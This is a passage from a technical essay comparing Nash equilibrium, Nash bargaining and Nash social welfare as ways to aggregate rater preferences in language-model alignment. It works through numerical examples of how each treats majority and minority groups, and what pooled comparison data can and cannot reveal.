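| No party falls below its disagreement utility | No: the minority falls from 0.2 to 0 | Yes | No: the majority falls from 0.8 to 0.6 |
| At least 39% of the best average utility (β = 5) | Yes | No: 19% with 100 raters | No: 19% with 100 raters |
| Unchanged by adding a constant to one group's utilities | Yes | Yes, if the disagreement point shifts too | No: A goes from 60% to 100% |
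| Unchanged by multiplying one group's utilities | Only if choices are not noisy | Yes, if the disagreement point changes too | Yes |
| Unchanged by exact duplicates | Yes | Yes, if the disagreement point stays put | Yes |

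## Judging the claim that the equilibrium preserves minority preferences

In the 60/40 population, the equilibrium gives the minority nothing. Several papers nevertheless claim that it respects diverse or minority preferences. Their evidence comes from populations with no Condorcet winner, where the equilibrium policy has to vary its responses.

### The case for the claim

Munos and colleagues illustrate the claim with three responses, A, B and C, and three types of rater. Each type has a preference in only one pair of responses and chooses at random in the other two. The first type prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. The first type makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, for a small ε, and each of the others makes up 1/3 + ε/2.

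B's win rate over A is the share of raters who prefer B plus half of everyone else, which is (1/3 − ε) + (2/3 + ε)/2 = 2/3 − ε/2. By the same calculation, A beats C and C beats B, each with a win rate of 2/3 + ε/4. These majorities form a cycle, so each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A and B each get 1/3 + ε/2, and C gets 1/3 − ε.

Reward-based training would produce a model that always gives A if ε is slightly above zero, because A then has the highest average win rate, and always gives B if ε is slightly below zero. The equilibrium is nearly the same in both cases. Munos and colleagues consider it better aligned with the diversity of preferences, because it produces three responses and each type prefers one of them.

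Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If no two responses tie, the equilibrium gives a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise it mixes at least three. If a policy always gives the same response and some other response beats it, a rival that always gives the other response wins more than half the comparisons, so the policy can't be an equilibrium. A policy that mixes two responses can't be one either, because a rival could always give whichever of the two beats the other.

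A cycle among some of the responses isn't enough to make the equilibrium mix responses. In one of the paper's examples, A, B and C form a cycle, but a fourth response beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth response.

Liu and colleagues then ask how often a Condorcet winner exists under the Luce model of rankings. Each response has a positive weight within a fixed range. A rater fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later place in the same way from the remaining responses. Raters draw their rankings independently.

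With m raters and n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. For three raters this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the probability. For any even number of raters it is 1/n. The probability still goes to zero if a limited number of raters, always fewer than half, have arbitrary rankings. From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences even without a penalty that holds the policy near the reference.

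### Majority rule as a fairness ideal

Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend the equilibrium on different grounds. They want a model to give the majority's favourite when one exists, to randomize when majority preferences form a cycle, and to ignore irrelevant alternatives. They also cite a theorem that maximal lotteries are the only randomized rule to satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions, which no non-random voting rule can meet without making one voter a dictator. When they trained Gemma 2 2B on cyclic colour preferences, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. They conclude that such methods better reflect the majority's will, which is a different claim from protecting minorities.

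Majority rule also has a serious claim to fairness. Brandl and colleagues describe it as the only reasonable and fair non-random rule for choosing between two options, citing a theorem by May (1952). May's conditions are that the rule treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds to added support. In a single decision, going against the majority means that fewer people get the option they prefer.

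May's argument is weaker if the rule can randomize, as a language model can. Brandl and colleagues point out that there are then infinitely many reasonable rules for choosing between two options, including one that picks each option with a probability equal to its share of support. They add that randomizing suits frequent decisions because the results even out over time. A language model may answer the same kind of question millions of times, and under majority rule the same minority could lose every time.

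In a footnote, Brandl and colleagues quote the political scientists Felsenthal and Machover (1992) as saying that "nothing could be fairer" than a maximal lottery. Felsenthal and Machover were discussing whether a society would accept so much chance in public elections, and they noted that the free men of ancient Athens chose officeholders by lot. In the quoted passage, they take the lottery's fairness as settled and give no criterion for it.

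The remark also concerns a slightly different lottery from the equilibrium of the preference game. According to Brandl and colleagues, Felsenthal and Machover counted only which option won each majority contest, not the margin. In a three-way cycle, their version always gives each option a probability of one third, whereas the equilibrium probabilities depend on the margins.

### Who benefits when the equilibrium mixes

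Setting ε = 0.1 in the example from Munos and colleagues shows that the probabilities do not follow the sizes of the groups:

| Raters who prefer | Share of raters | Probability of the response they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| B to A | 23.3% | 38.3% |
| A to C | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| C to B | 38.3% | 23.3% |

A and B also have equal probabilities whatever the value of ε, so raters who care only about getting B instead of A gain nothing when their group grows. If they make up two thirds of the population (ε = −1/3), the policy outputs A and B one sixth of the time each. The other two thirds of the time it outputs C, which these raters neither prefer nor reject in any comparison.

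A policy can mix many responses and still give a minority nothing it prefers. Suppose a model can word A in hundreds of ways, and raters disagree about the wording so much that no version beats all the others. Then there is no Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium has to mix. But 60% of raters still prefer every version of A to every version of B. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium uses only responses from the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. Here that set contains only versions of A, so the 40% who prefer B never get it.

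A cycle with groups of different sizes is a more favorable case for the claim. Suppose 45% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The margins are 40, 50 and 10 points, so the equilibrium gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%.

If first, second and last place are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the largest group has an expected utility of 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55. The group of 30% gets 0.30 and the group of 25% gets 0.65. The smallest group does best, and a group only slightly larger does worst. (The smallest group comes out ahead of the largest whenever second place is worth more than 0.25.)

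The reason is that each response's probability depends on a contest in which it takes no part. Call the three shares a, b and c, in the order above. As long as none exceeds one half, the equilibrium probabilities are

A: 1 − 2c, B: 1 − 2a, C: 1 − 2b.

The probability of B thus depends only on how many raters rank A first. If the largest group grows from 45% to 49% by taking members from the group that ranks B first, the probability of A stays at 50%, B falls to 2% and C rises to 48%. Gaining members therefore lowers the largest group's utility from 0.55 to 0.51. At 51%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the group's utility jumps to 1.

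The policy that maximizes the welfare product, weighted by group size, gives response A 48.3% of the time, B 38.3% and C 13.3%. The groups' utilities are then 0.675, 0.45 and 0.375, in proportion to their sizes. This is because the three utilities sum to 1.5 for every response, and dividing a fixed total in proportion to the weights maximizes a weighted product.

In this population the equilibrium happens to give every group a utility at least equal to its share, but this does not hold for every population. With shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, the 35% group's utility is only 0.25, below its share.

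### How far the Luce model fits raters

Condorcet winners are rare in the Luce model because the panels of raters are small, not because of lasting disagreement. All raters in the model draw their rankings from the same distribution, so no group has stable tastes of its own. Across a very large population, the share who rank one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The response with the highest weight is then the Condorcet winner, and Liu and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry the equilibrium always gives that response.

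Suppose one response has a weight of 2 and all the others have a weight of 1. In a large population, two thirds of raters prefer it to each alternative. In a panel of three, each alternative still has a 26% chance of winning at least two votes against it. With enough alternatives, at least one nearly always beats it, so the equilibrium mixes. Adding more raters for the same set of responses would eventually remove the mixing.

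Near-duplicates are a further problem, because the result depends on the number of responses and the model assumes that each additional one can land anywhere in a rater's ranking. Real raters would usually place two paraphrases next to each other. If a language model can produce millions of texts that express only a few distinct positions, the relevant number of responses may be closer to the number of positions. Brandl and colleagues' result on variants supports this reading, since adding versions that every rater ranks together does not change the probability of any other response.

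The fixed range of weights is also a strong assumption for text. If 99.9% of raters prefer a sensible answer to gibberish, the sensible answer's weight is 999 times that of the gibberish, and the bound on the probability of a Condorcet winner grows with a high power of that ratio. Even with equal weights and three raters, the explicit bound falls below 1 only with more than about 10^30 responses. Liu and colleagues' simulations do follow the predicted rate with far fewer responses.

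Evidence from elections suggests that Condorcet winners are common. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies that found cycles are possible but probably not widespread. They also report simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. Elections have far fewer options than a language model has responses, so we can't tell from these figures how often raters' preferences form cycles, but they suggest that a developer should measure this instead of inferring it from the Luce model.

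If more than half the raters share a favourite response, that response is the Condorcet winner, whatever the model and however many alternatives there are, so that majority alone determines the equilibrium.

### Population-proportional alignment

The equilibrium also fails the population-proportional standard of Kim and colleagues, which requires every group's favourite to keep some fraction of its proportional probability. In their simplest counterexample, A and B are nearly tied, and a tiny shift in support switches the policy from always giving A to always giving B. The smooth behaviour that Munos and colleagues found in their cycle therefore does not hold for the equilibrium in general.

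Their proof that the equilibrium fails at every level uses a population with many groups, each with a different favourite. The groups are equal in size, except that one is slightly larger and another slightly smaller. Within each group, raters split evenly on every comparison that doesn't involve their favourite, so the largest group's favourite narrowly beats every other response. With 100 groups, the equilibrium can always produce a response that about 1% of raters rank first and never produce the favourites of the other 99%.

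A better training method could not fix this, because Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always choose a Condorcet winner and also meet their standard, however small the required fraction.

Their alternative starts from each response's worst win rate against any other response. Raters who rank a response first choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population cannot exceed that worst win rate. The method gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit. In the 60/40 population the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy matches the population. The method also recovers the group sizes exactly in the 45/30/25 cycle:

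| Policy in the cycle | A | B | C | Utility of the 45% | Utility of the 30% | Utility of the 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.425 | 0.475 |
| Welfare product, weighted by size | 48.3% | 38.3% | 13.3% | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.375 |

Even when the probabilities match the population, the group of 25% gets more utility than the group of 30%, because its second choice appears more often.

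The upper limits can also be loose. In the earlier population with a compromise response, nobody ranks the compromise first, but its worst win rate is 40%. The method gives A 43% of the time and B and the compromise 29% each, so B, the minority's favourite, appears less often than its 40% support. Different populations can produce identical win rates. Kim and colleagues show that no method using only win rates can guarantee every group more than 2/M of the probability proportional to its size, where M is the number of responses, which is one tenth when there are 20 responses.

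They also compare how much a group can gain by lying. Take three groups with 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of the raters, each split evenly on the responses it doesn't favour. The equilibrium always gives the first group's favourite. If everyone in the third group claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first's, the majorities form a cycle, and the probability of giving the third group's favourite rises from 0 to 94%. Under the alternative method, the same lie raises it from 33% to 37%.

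Kim and colleagues ran an experiment using 1,297 people's real rankings of 20 films. The equilibrium won 77% of comparisons against a policy that picks films at random, and reward-based training won 78%. Both gave zero probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. The alternative method won only 60%, but it picked every film at least 49% as often as exact proportionality would require. The method has a setting that moves the policy gradually towards the majority's choice. As they increased it, the win rate rose to 78% and the proportionality fell to zero.

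They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of RLHF that skips the separate reward model. On questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated raters, the least well represented colour got 9% of its proportional probability under their method and essentially none under DPO. Their method's win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. The differences were smaller on more realistic prompts, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons. For groups that preferred different styles, the proportionality figure was 50% under their method and 38% under DPO, and the win rates were 84% and 85% respectively. These tests did not include the equilibrium, so the evidence against it comes from the proof and the film data.

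### Matching preferences exactly

Developers could keep the game but change the payoff for winning. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the payoff is some function of the win rate. It shows that the equilibrium still always gives a Condorcet winner as long as a winning response receives at least as much as a tie and a losing one receives less than a tie. This makes the result robust to errors in the preference model that don't reverse any majority. It also means that changing the payoffs in this way will not help the 40%.

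Their target is preference matching, which they define for preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A policy matches preferences if each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two responses, each one's probability then equals its win rate, so a 51/49 split in preferences produces a 51/49 policy.

Shi and colleagues prove that no game of a certain practical kind has this policy as its only equilibrium for every possible target. In these games, the payoff is a constant when both players give the same response, and otherwise a smooth function of the ratio between the two responses' target probabilities. A Bradley–Terry win rate depends only on this ratio, so the theorem covers every smooth transformation of the win rates.

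The impossibility disappears if the payoffs may depend on the number of possible responses. For the 60/40 population, the formula from Shi and colleagues gives the first player a payoff of 1 when both players give the same response, −2/3 for giving A against B, and −1.5 for giving B against A. Giving A 60% of the time then yields exactly zero on average whatever the opponent does, while any other policy averages below zero against some opponents. The formula is impractical for a language model because the number of possible responses is enormous and unknown. The obstacle is specific to games of this kind. Shi and colleagues note that earlier researchers achieved preference matching by modifying the RLHF objective.

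### When users see several responses

A model can also generate several responses and let the user choose. This should help minorities, since a user needs only one good response in the set. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) measures the benefit by drawing k responses from a policy and finding the share of users who prefer at least one of them to a rival's single response. A policy's guarantee is the lowest such share against any rival.

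Sampling the equilibrium policy repeatedly may add almost nothing. In the 60/40 population, all k responses are A, so 40% of users prefer a rival that gives B, whether k is 2 or 200. In a 51/49 population, the guarantee stays at 51% for every k. Cai and Zheng prove that for any margin, there is a population in which the equilibrium's guarantee exceeds one half by no more than that margin for every k.

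A different game achieves a guarantee of k/(k + 1), the best possible in general, which is 67% for two responses and 90% for nine. Each of its k + 1 players gives one response and wins when a user prefers it to all the others. At a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and none can win more often by switching policies. So a response from any other policy beats all k responses drawn from the shared policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

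For the 60/40 population, if users pick at random among identical copies of their favourite, the new policy gives A 80% of the time when two responses are shown. This falls to 64% with four responses and about 60% with nine, close to the population's split.

The guarantee covers only responses that more than 1/(k + 1) of users rank first, where k is the number of responses shown. If 30% of users share a favourite, it may never appear when two responses are shown, but it must appear when three are. Training is also harder than in the two-player game. Cai and Zheng report no general guarantee that self-play reaches the equilibrium when k is greater than 1.

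## Cases in which two of the three give the same answer

If two constructions always give the same policy, a theorem about one also holds for the other. A developer can make the bargaining solution and the welfare product agree by choosing their inputs. Economists have also proved that an equilibrium can maximize the welfare product in elections, but voters judge something that raters never see.

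### Bargaining measured from zero

Nash bargaining and Nash social welfare maximize the same product if they use the same parties and weights and every disagreement utility is zero, since each party's gain then equals its utility. In the 60/40 population, bargaining with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 corresponds to a welfare product with one factor per rater, and bargaining between two equal parties corresponds to one factor per group.

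Kaneko (1980), in *An extension of the Nash bargaining problem and the Nash social welfare*, proved a general equivalence between the Nash bargaining solution and Nash social welfare. Nash's bargaining solution covers only convex sets of outcomes, whereas a welfare function can rank any list of alternatives, so Kaneko first extended the solution to nonconvex sets. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, use the same extended solution with the disagreement point fixed at zero. They assume that no feasible outcome gives anyone less than zero and that at least one gives everyone more. The disagreement point then serves as the "origin" that Nakamura and Kaneko require.

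The extension weakens Nash's guarantee that parties in symmetric positions gain equally. Suppose a developer must always give the same response and can choose either one worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.4 to the minority or one worth 0.4 to the majority and 0.9 to the minority. With equal weights, both have a product of 0.36, so the extended solution contains both. It treats the parties alike, but either response gives one party more than twice as much as the other. Xu and Yoshihara describe such solutions as anonymous but inequitable. If lotteries are allowed, a coin toss between the two responses restores equal gains, giving each party 0.65 and a higher product of 0.4225.

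The proportional guarantees for maximizing Nash social welfare also hold for Nash bargaining when the two use the same inputs, each rater is one party, and every disagreement utility is zero. Every policy then meets bargaining's own guarantee, that no party gets less than its disagreement utility, because no policy gives any party less than zero.

The reasons for using the formula can still differ. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, notes that critics reject Nash's fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing outcomes can change the parties' bargaining power. That objection is no longer persuasive if someone has already chosen a welfare function. Scale invariance is then the axiom in doubt, because a planner who can measure how strongly people care may want the answer to depend on that strength.

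A developer whose disagreement point is a reference policy could try to make Nash bargaining and Nash social welfare match again by subtracting each party's disagreement utility and treating the remainder as its utility. This works only among policies that leave nobody worse off than the reference. Suppose the reference gives answers A and B half the time each, so the disagreement point is (0.5, 0.5), and the model can also give a useless answer worth 0 to everyone. Always giving the useless answer changes each party's utility by −0.5, so the product of the changes is +0.25. No mixture of A and B has a product above zero, so a program that maximized the product without checking for losses would choose to always give the useless answer.

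### An election whose equilibrium maximizes the product

A match between the equilibrium and the welfare product is more surprising, because the definition of the equilibrium involves no product of utilities. Coughlin and Nitzan (1981), in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima*, found such a match in a model of two-candidate elections and described it as unexpected support for Nash's view of bargaining.

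Each candidate announces a platform and wants as many votes as possible. Voter i chooses platform x over platform y with probability

uᵢ(x) / (uᵢ(x) + uᵢ(y)).

A voter who values x at 0.6 and y at 0.3 therefore votes for x two times in three. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected votes for x. If the candidate moves x slightly, the expected votes change at the rate

Σ uᵢ′(x) uᵢ(y) / (uᵢ(x) + uᵢ(y))².

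When both candidates offer the same platform, y equals x and this becomes

Σ uᵢ′(x) / (4uᵢ(x)) = ¼ × the slope of Σ ln uᵢ(x).

At an equilibrium away from the edges of the platform space, no small move gains votes, so the slope of the sum of log utilities is zero in every direction. If that sum is strictly concave, its slope is zero only at its maximum, where the product of utilities is also highest.

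In equilibrium, the candidates must offer the same platform because the game is symmetric and their votes add up to a constant. If one offering x and the other offering y were an equilibrium, then both offering x and both offering y would be equilibria too, so x and y would both have to be the platform that maximizes the product.

An equilibrium exists if utilities are positive, continuous and concave, and the set of platforms is closed, bounded and convex. When the rival's platform is fixed, the chance of winning a vote rises with the voter's utility, but at a decreasing rate. A candidate's expected vote is therefore a concave function of the platform, so if no small move improves a platform, no large move does either. *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium* (Duggan, 2004), a survey of such models, derives existence from continuity and concavity in this way.

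A language model's policy could serve as a platform, because policies form a convex set and a rater's expected utility is linear in the policy, and therefore concave. If the 60/40 raters voted on whole policies by this rule, the equilibrium would be a policy that gives A 60% of the time. Against it, a policy that always gives A would win 37.5% of the vote (0.6 × 1/(1 + 0.6)), and one that gives A and B equally often would win 49.5%.

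### How much randomness the result needs

Banks and Duggan generalized the theorem in *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections* (2005). As Duggan's survey presents their model, a voter chooses x if uᵢ(x) is at least βᵢuᵢ(y), where βᵢ is a random bias towards the other candidate. Coughlin and Nitzan's voting rule is a special case. The general version requires smooth, positive utilities with strictly concave logarithms, and the probability density of βᵢ at 1, the point of no bias, must be the same for every voter.

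Their proof takes logarithms, so the voter compares ln uᵢ(x) with ln uᵢ(y) + ln βᵢ. Earlier work had shown that when voters add their biases to utilities, vote-seeking candidates can converge only on the platform with the highest sum of utilities. Replacing each utility with ln uᵢ turns that sum into the logarithm of the product of utilities.

This shows where any equilibrium away from the edges must be, but not that one exists. Suppose voters on the 60/40 population choose more decisively, with probability uᵢ(x)⁴ / (uᵢ(x)⁴ + uᵢ(y)⁴). Giving A 60% of the time still satisfies the slope condition, and small moves away from that policy still lose votes. But always giving A now wins 53% of the vote against it, so the 60% policy is no longer an equilibrium. Another paper by Coughlin and Nitzan, *Directional and local electoral equilibria with probabilistic voting* (1981), avoids concavity conditions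 by studying equilibria that only have to hold against small moves.

Duggan reports that when voting is close to deterministic, there is no equilibrium in which each candidate chooses a single platform. Candidates can randomize over platforms instead, and when the platforms lie on a line, their positions approach the median voter's favourite as the randomness in voting disappears. So even in elections, the link to Nash welfare depends on voters choosing quite randomly, and majority rule returns as their choices become more reliable.

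### Raters compare responses, not policies

In Nash learning, a rater sees one response from each policy but not how often the policies would give those responses. If we apply Coughlin and Nitzan's formula to single responses in the 60/40 population, a majority rater chooses A with probability 1/(1 + 0) = 1 and a minority rater never does, so the win rate and the equilibrium do not change.

The equilibrium would still always give A if each group valued its less preferred response at 0.1 instead of 0, because A would still win 58% of comparisons. Voting on whole policies by the same formula would instead give A 62% of the time.

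Even showing raters whole policies would not be enough:

| What raters compare in the 60/40 population | How they choose | How often the equilibrium gives A |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses | Always the one they value more | 100% |
| Single responses | In proportion to utility | 100% |
| Whole policies | Always the one with higher expected utility | 100% |
| Whole policies | By a Bradley–Terry model of expected utility | 100% |
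| Whole policies | In proportion to expected utility | 60% |

The Bradley–Terry row differs from the last row because the probability depends on the difference between two utilities instead of their ratio. Each majority rater favours the policy that gives A more often, and each minority rater favours the other policy equally strongly, so the majority outweighs the minority.

To use the election theorem, a developer would therefore need to show raters enough output from each policy to judge it as a whole, and would need evidence that raters choose policies in proportion to expected utility. Choosing in proportion to utility also requires utility to have a meaningful zero point, which comparisons between responses do not provide.

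### When 60% prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 5

The equilibrium and the welfare product can also disagree about which of two single responses is better. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, each with their own rewards. Sixty percent have a reward for A that is 2 higher than their reward for B, and 40% have a reward for B that is 5 higher. The majority chooses A 88.1% of the time and the minority 0.7% of the time, so A's win rate is

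0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.531.

The equilibrium always gives A, but among 100 raters the total reward favours B by 200 (40 × 5) to 120 (60 × 2).

If we define a rater's utility as e raised to the reward, the logarithm of the product of utilities is the sum of the rewards, so Nash welfare also favours B. This definition also turns the Bradley–Terry formula into Coughlin and Nitzan's voting rule. Each majority rater values A about 7.4 times as much as B, and each minority rater values B about 148 times as much as A. Coughlin and Nitzan's theorem still does not apply, because the candidates cannot move gradually between two separate responses.

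A reward difference of 5 raises the win rate only slightly more than a difference of 2 because choice probabilities level off near 100%. For small differences d, the probability is close to 1/2 + d/4, so the win rate follows the total reward. If all the differences were a tenth as large, A's win rate would fall to 48% and the equilibrium would switch to B, which also has the higher welfare product.

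McKelvey and Patty (1999), in *A Theory of Voting in Large Elections*, use a similar effect to prove that candidates in a large electorate converge on the platform with the highest expected sum of utilities. In their model, each voter knows that a single vote is very unlikely to decide the election, so policy differences have little effect on any one vote, and each voter chooses among the candidates with nearly equal probability. A rater comparing two responses has no such reason to discount the difference between them.

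McKelvey and Patty also point out that assuming that all voters are equally noisy fixes the scale of their utilities, and therefore each voter's weight in the sum. The minority's reward difference of 5 could likewise reflect more consistent answers rather than stronger feelings. Duggan sees no special moral basis for comparing people's utilities in this way.

If utility is defined as e raised to the reward, the sum of the rewards for a single response equals the logarithm of the product of the utilities. Maximizing total reward and maximizing Nash welfare therefore both select B when the choice is between single responses. The two objectives differ when a policy mixes responses, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Maximizing the sum of expected rewards means always giving B, while maximizing the product of expected utilities means giving A 54% of the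 time.

The exponential scale removes one ambiguity, because an unknown constant added to a rater's rewards becomes a factor that multiplies that rater's utility, which leaves the welfare optimum unchanged. But the developer must then defend the assumption that raters value lotteries on that scale, and comparisons of single responses cannot test that assumption.

### Consensus, symmetry and ties

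If every rater has the same favourite response, all three constructions give that response when there is no KL penalty. It beats every alternative in the preference game and gives every rater the highest possible utility, so it maximises both the product of utilities and the product of gains. Prompts on which all raters agree therefore cannot show which construction a developer used.

The three methods can also agree when groups' preferences conflict symmetrically. In the three-way cycle with equal groups, suppose each group values its first, second and last choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. The equilibrium mixes the three options evenly, which gives every group 0.5. The groups' utilities always sum to 1.5, so this equal division also maximizes their product. Nash bargaining gives the same mixture if the groups have equal bargaining power and each gets zero without a deal. This agreement comes from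 the symmetry of the population and did not hold in the earlier cycle, where the groups differed in size.

With an exact 50/50 split between A and B, every policy is an equilibrium, including the even lottery that maximizes the welfare product and the policy of always giving A. Adding a KL penalty selects the reference policy, because every response has a win rate of one half, so moving away from the reference gains nothing. The trained model then maximizes the welfare product only if the reference policy already did.

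## Checking a paper's fairness claim against its data and wording

The three constructions agree only in special cases, so a reader who meets "Nash" in a fairness claim has to work out which one the developers computed and whom it protects. It helps to ask five questions in this order, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary:

1. Who are the players or parties? A guarantee for the players protects people only if the players are people or stand for them.
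2. What does the method compare or multiply? Comparing policies by win rate leads to an equilibrium. Multiplying gains over a baseline is bargaining, and multiplying utilities is social welfare. A sum of logarithms is a product in another form.
3. Where is the zero of utility? A bargaining claim needs a disagreement point and a reason for choosing it. A welfare claim needs an outcome that counts as worth nothing, and any constant that developers add to keep the logarithms finite moves that zero.
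4. Do the data record who made each comparison? Without labels for raters or groups, a developer usually can't tell what any group wants.
5. Which theorem does the paper cite, and for which construction? The theorem's assumptions must also fit the way the developers collected their data.

### What pooled comparisons leave out

A developer can compute the Nash equilibrium from pooled win rates alone, without knowing which rater made which judgment. Nash bargaining and Nash social welfare require utilities for each party.

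In the example from Zhong and colleagues, half the raters value response A at 1, B at 1/2 and C at 0, and the other half value them in reverse. Pooling their preferences makes every pair of responses tie, so every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always gives A, which half the raters value at 0. A developer would see the same ties in the pooled data if half the raters ranked the responses B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but the compromise would then be A instead of B.

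Kim and colleagues showed that pooled win rates can't guarantee each group its exact share, because populations with different favourites can produce the same win rates. Here, A is the favourite of half the raters in the first population and of nobody in the second.

With a label on each comparison, the developer can see that B is the only response that neither of the original halves ranks last. But whether B is the best choice also depends on how much people value it. A coin toss between A and C gives everyone an expected utility of 0.5, so it would be better than B if B were worth 0.4 to everyone and worse if B were worth 0.6.

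If raters always chose the option they value more, their labelled comparisons would be identical in all three cases. If their choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, the first half picks A over B 62% of the time when B is worth 0.5 and 65% when it is worth 0.4. A developer with enough labelled data could then tell the cases apart.

### Whether a 60% win rate hides a minority

A 60% win rate for A need not mean that 40% of raters want B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study which kinds of disagreement a developer can detect when raters must choose one of two responses. They assume that a rater with no preference tosses a fair coin. In their model, all of these populations produce the same 60%:

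| Population | How often two different raters disagree | How often one rater, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | 48% | 0% |
| 20% firmly prefer A and 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% |
| Every rater picks A six times in ten | 48% | 48% |

Always giving A fails 40% of raters in the first population and nobody in the second. In the third, no group of raters has a lasting preference for B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer can't distinguish such populations using anonymous choices, no matter how many there are.

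The developer can measure lasting disagreement by asking the same rater the same question twice and taking the gap between the two columns. Letting raters decline to choose also shows how many have no preference. Repeated questions alone are not enough, because the gap of 8 percentage points in the second row would also appear if half the raters picked A 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time.

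The proof assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, and the experiments use only synthetic data. With the margins from the simulations, the guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated answers to classify the disagreement over one pair of responses with 95% confidence, although the method worked reliably in simulations with at most 64 answers.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, without information about who made each comparison, no estimator of a standard type can reliably recover how much reward differences vary between users. This type includes the usual way of fitting reward models.

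### One comparison per rater or two

Developers often have no group labels, but they could ask each rater more than one question. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater isn't enough to determine which of two responses would score higher under a more egalitarian objective, such as the Nash product, but two are enough under certain conditions. They cite two papers for the result that one comparison isn't enough, and those papers propose different remedies.

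*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known text features and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights, every win rate is one half, whatever the weights are.

Chidambaram and colleagues' remedy is to ask each rater to pick a favourite from three responses. If rewards equal the utilities, raters in the two opposed halves above would pick B about 31% of the time overall, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. If the rewards were four times as large, they would pick B only 12% of the time. The pairwise win rates would be one half in every case. The researchers use a theorem from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per rater is enough to identify the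 whole distribution of weights. This requires, among other conditions, that the responses vary enough and that raters' tastes are unrelated to the questions they receive.

The test used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one answer per user. For each of the two opposites, the best model trained on three-way choices predicted that personality's preferences 58% of the time. Accuracy was 52% and 55% with pairwise choices, and 76% and 77% with the true labels. Adding a third option therefore improved accuracy, but closed only a small part of the gap between pairwise choices and true labels.

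Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two comparisons per voter identify the full distribution of tastes. In their model, a voter's tastes are a direction in the space of text features, and each comparison reveals only which side of a boundary the voter is on. When each voter answers one question, voters with opposite tastes cancel out. When each answers two, a voter who says yes to both has an opposite who says no to both, and each voter's two answers match. The share of voters whose answers match therefore carries information about how the population divides. A single answer per voter about whether a preference is strong is also enough to identify the distribution, for almost any definition of "strong".

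These results rest on three main assumptions: utility is linear in known features, every voter's weights have the same overall size, and the developer can construct a comparison in any direction. The second assumption explains why two papers Halpern co-wrote appear to conflict. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per voter is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, while Halpern and colleagues explain that win rates generally can't identify it. Without that assumption, voters can differ in how much they care overall, so a lukewarm majority and an intense one can produce the same win rates.

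Even a developer who knew the full distribution could not determine from it what maximizes the Nash product. Ge and colleagues note that the product requires strictly positive utilities, but in their model, a response worth 0.5 to one voter is worth −0.5 to a voter with opposite tastes. To make both utilities positive, the developer would again have to choose a constant to add, because comparisons don't determine it.

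### Checking what a theorem assumes

A theorem about the right construction may still rest on assumptions that the data don't meet. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of options and full information about each voter's preferences. In preference training, the number of possible responses is unlimited, each rater compares only a few of them, and the raters may not represent the population. They conclude that established results need adjusting before anyone applies them to RLHF.

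A paper can change what a property requires but keep the property's name. Condorcet consistency usually means always choosing a Condorcet winner. Dai and Fleisig propose a version for reward models that requires one response to score above another if its average reward across voters is higher. Suppose the majority in the 60/40 population prefers A by 0.1 and the minority prefers B by 1. B's average reward is then 0.34 higher, so B must score above A, even though A is the Condorcet winner in the usual sense.

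### Three papers that use the name

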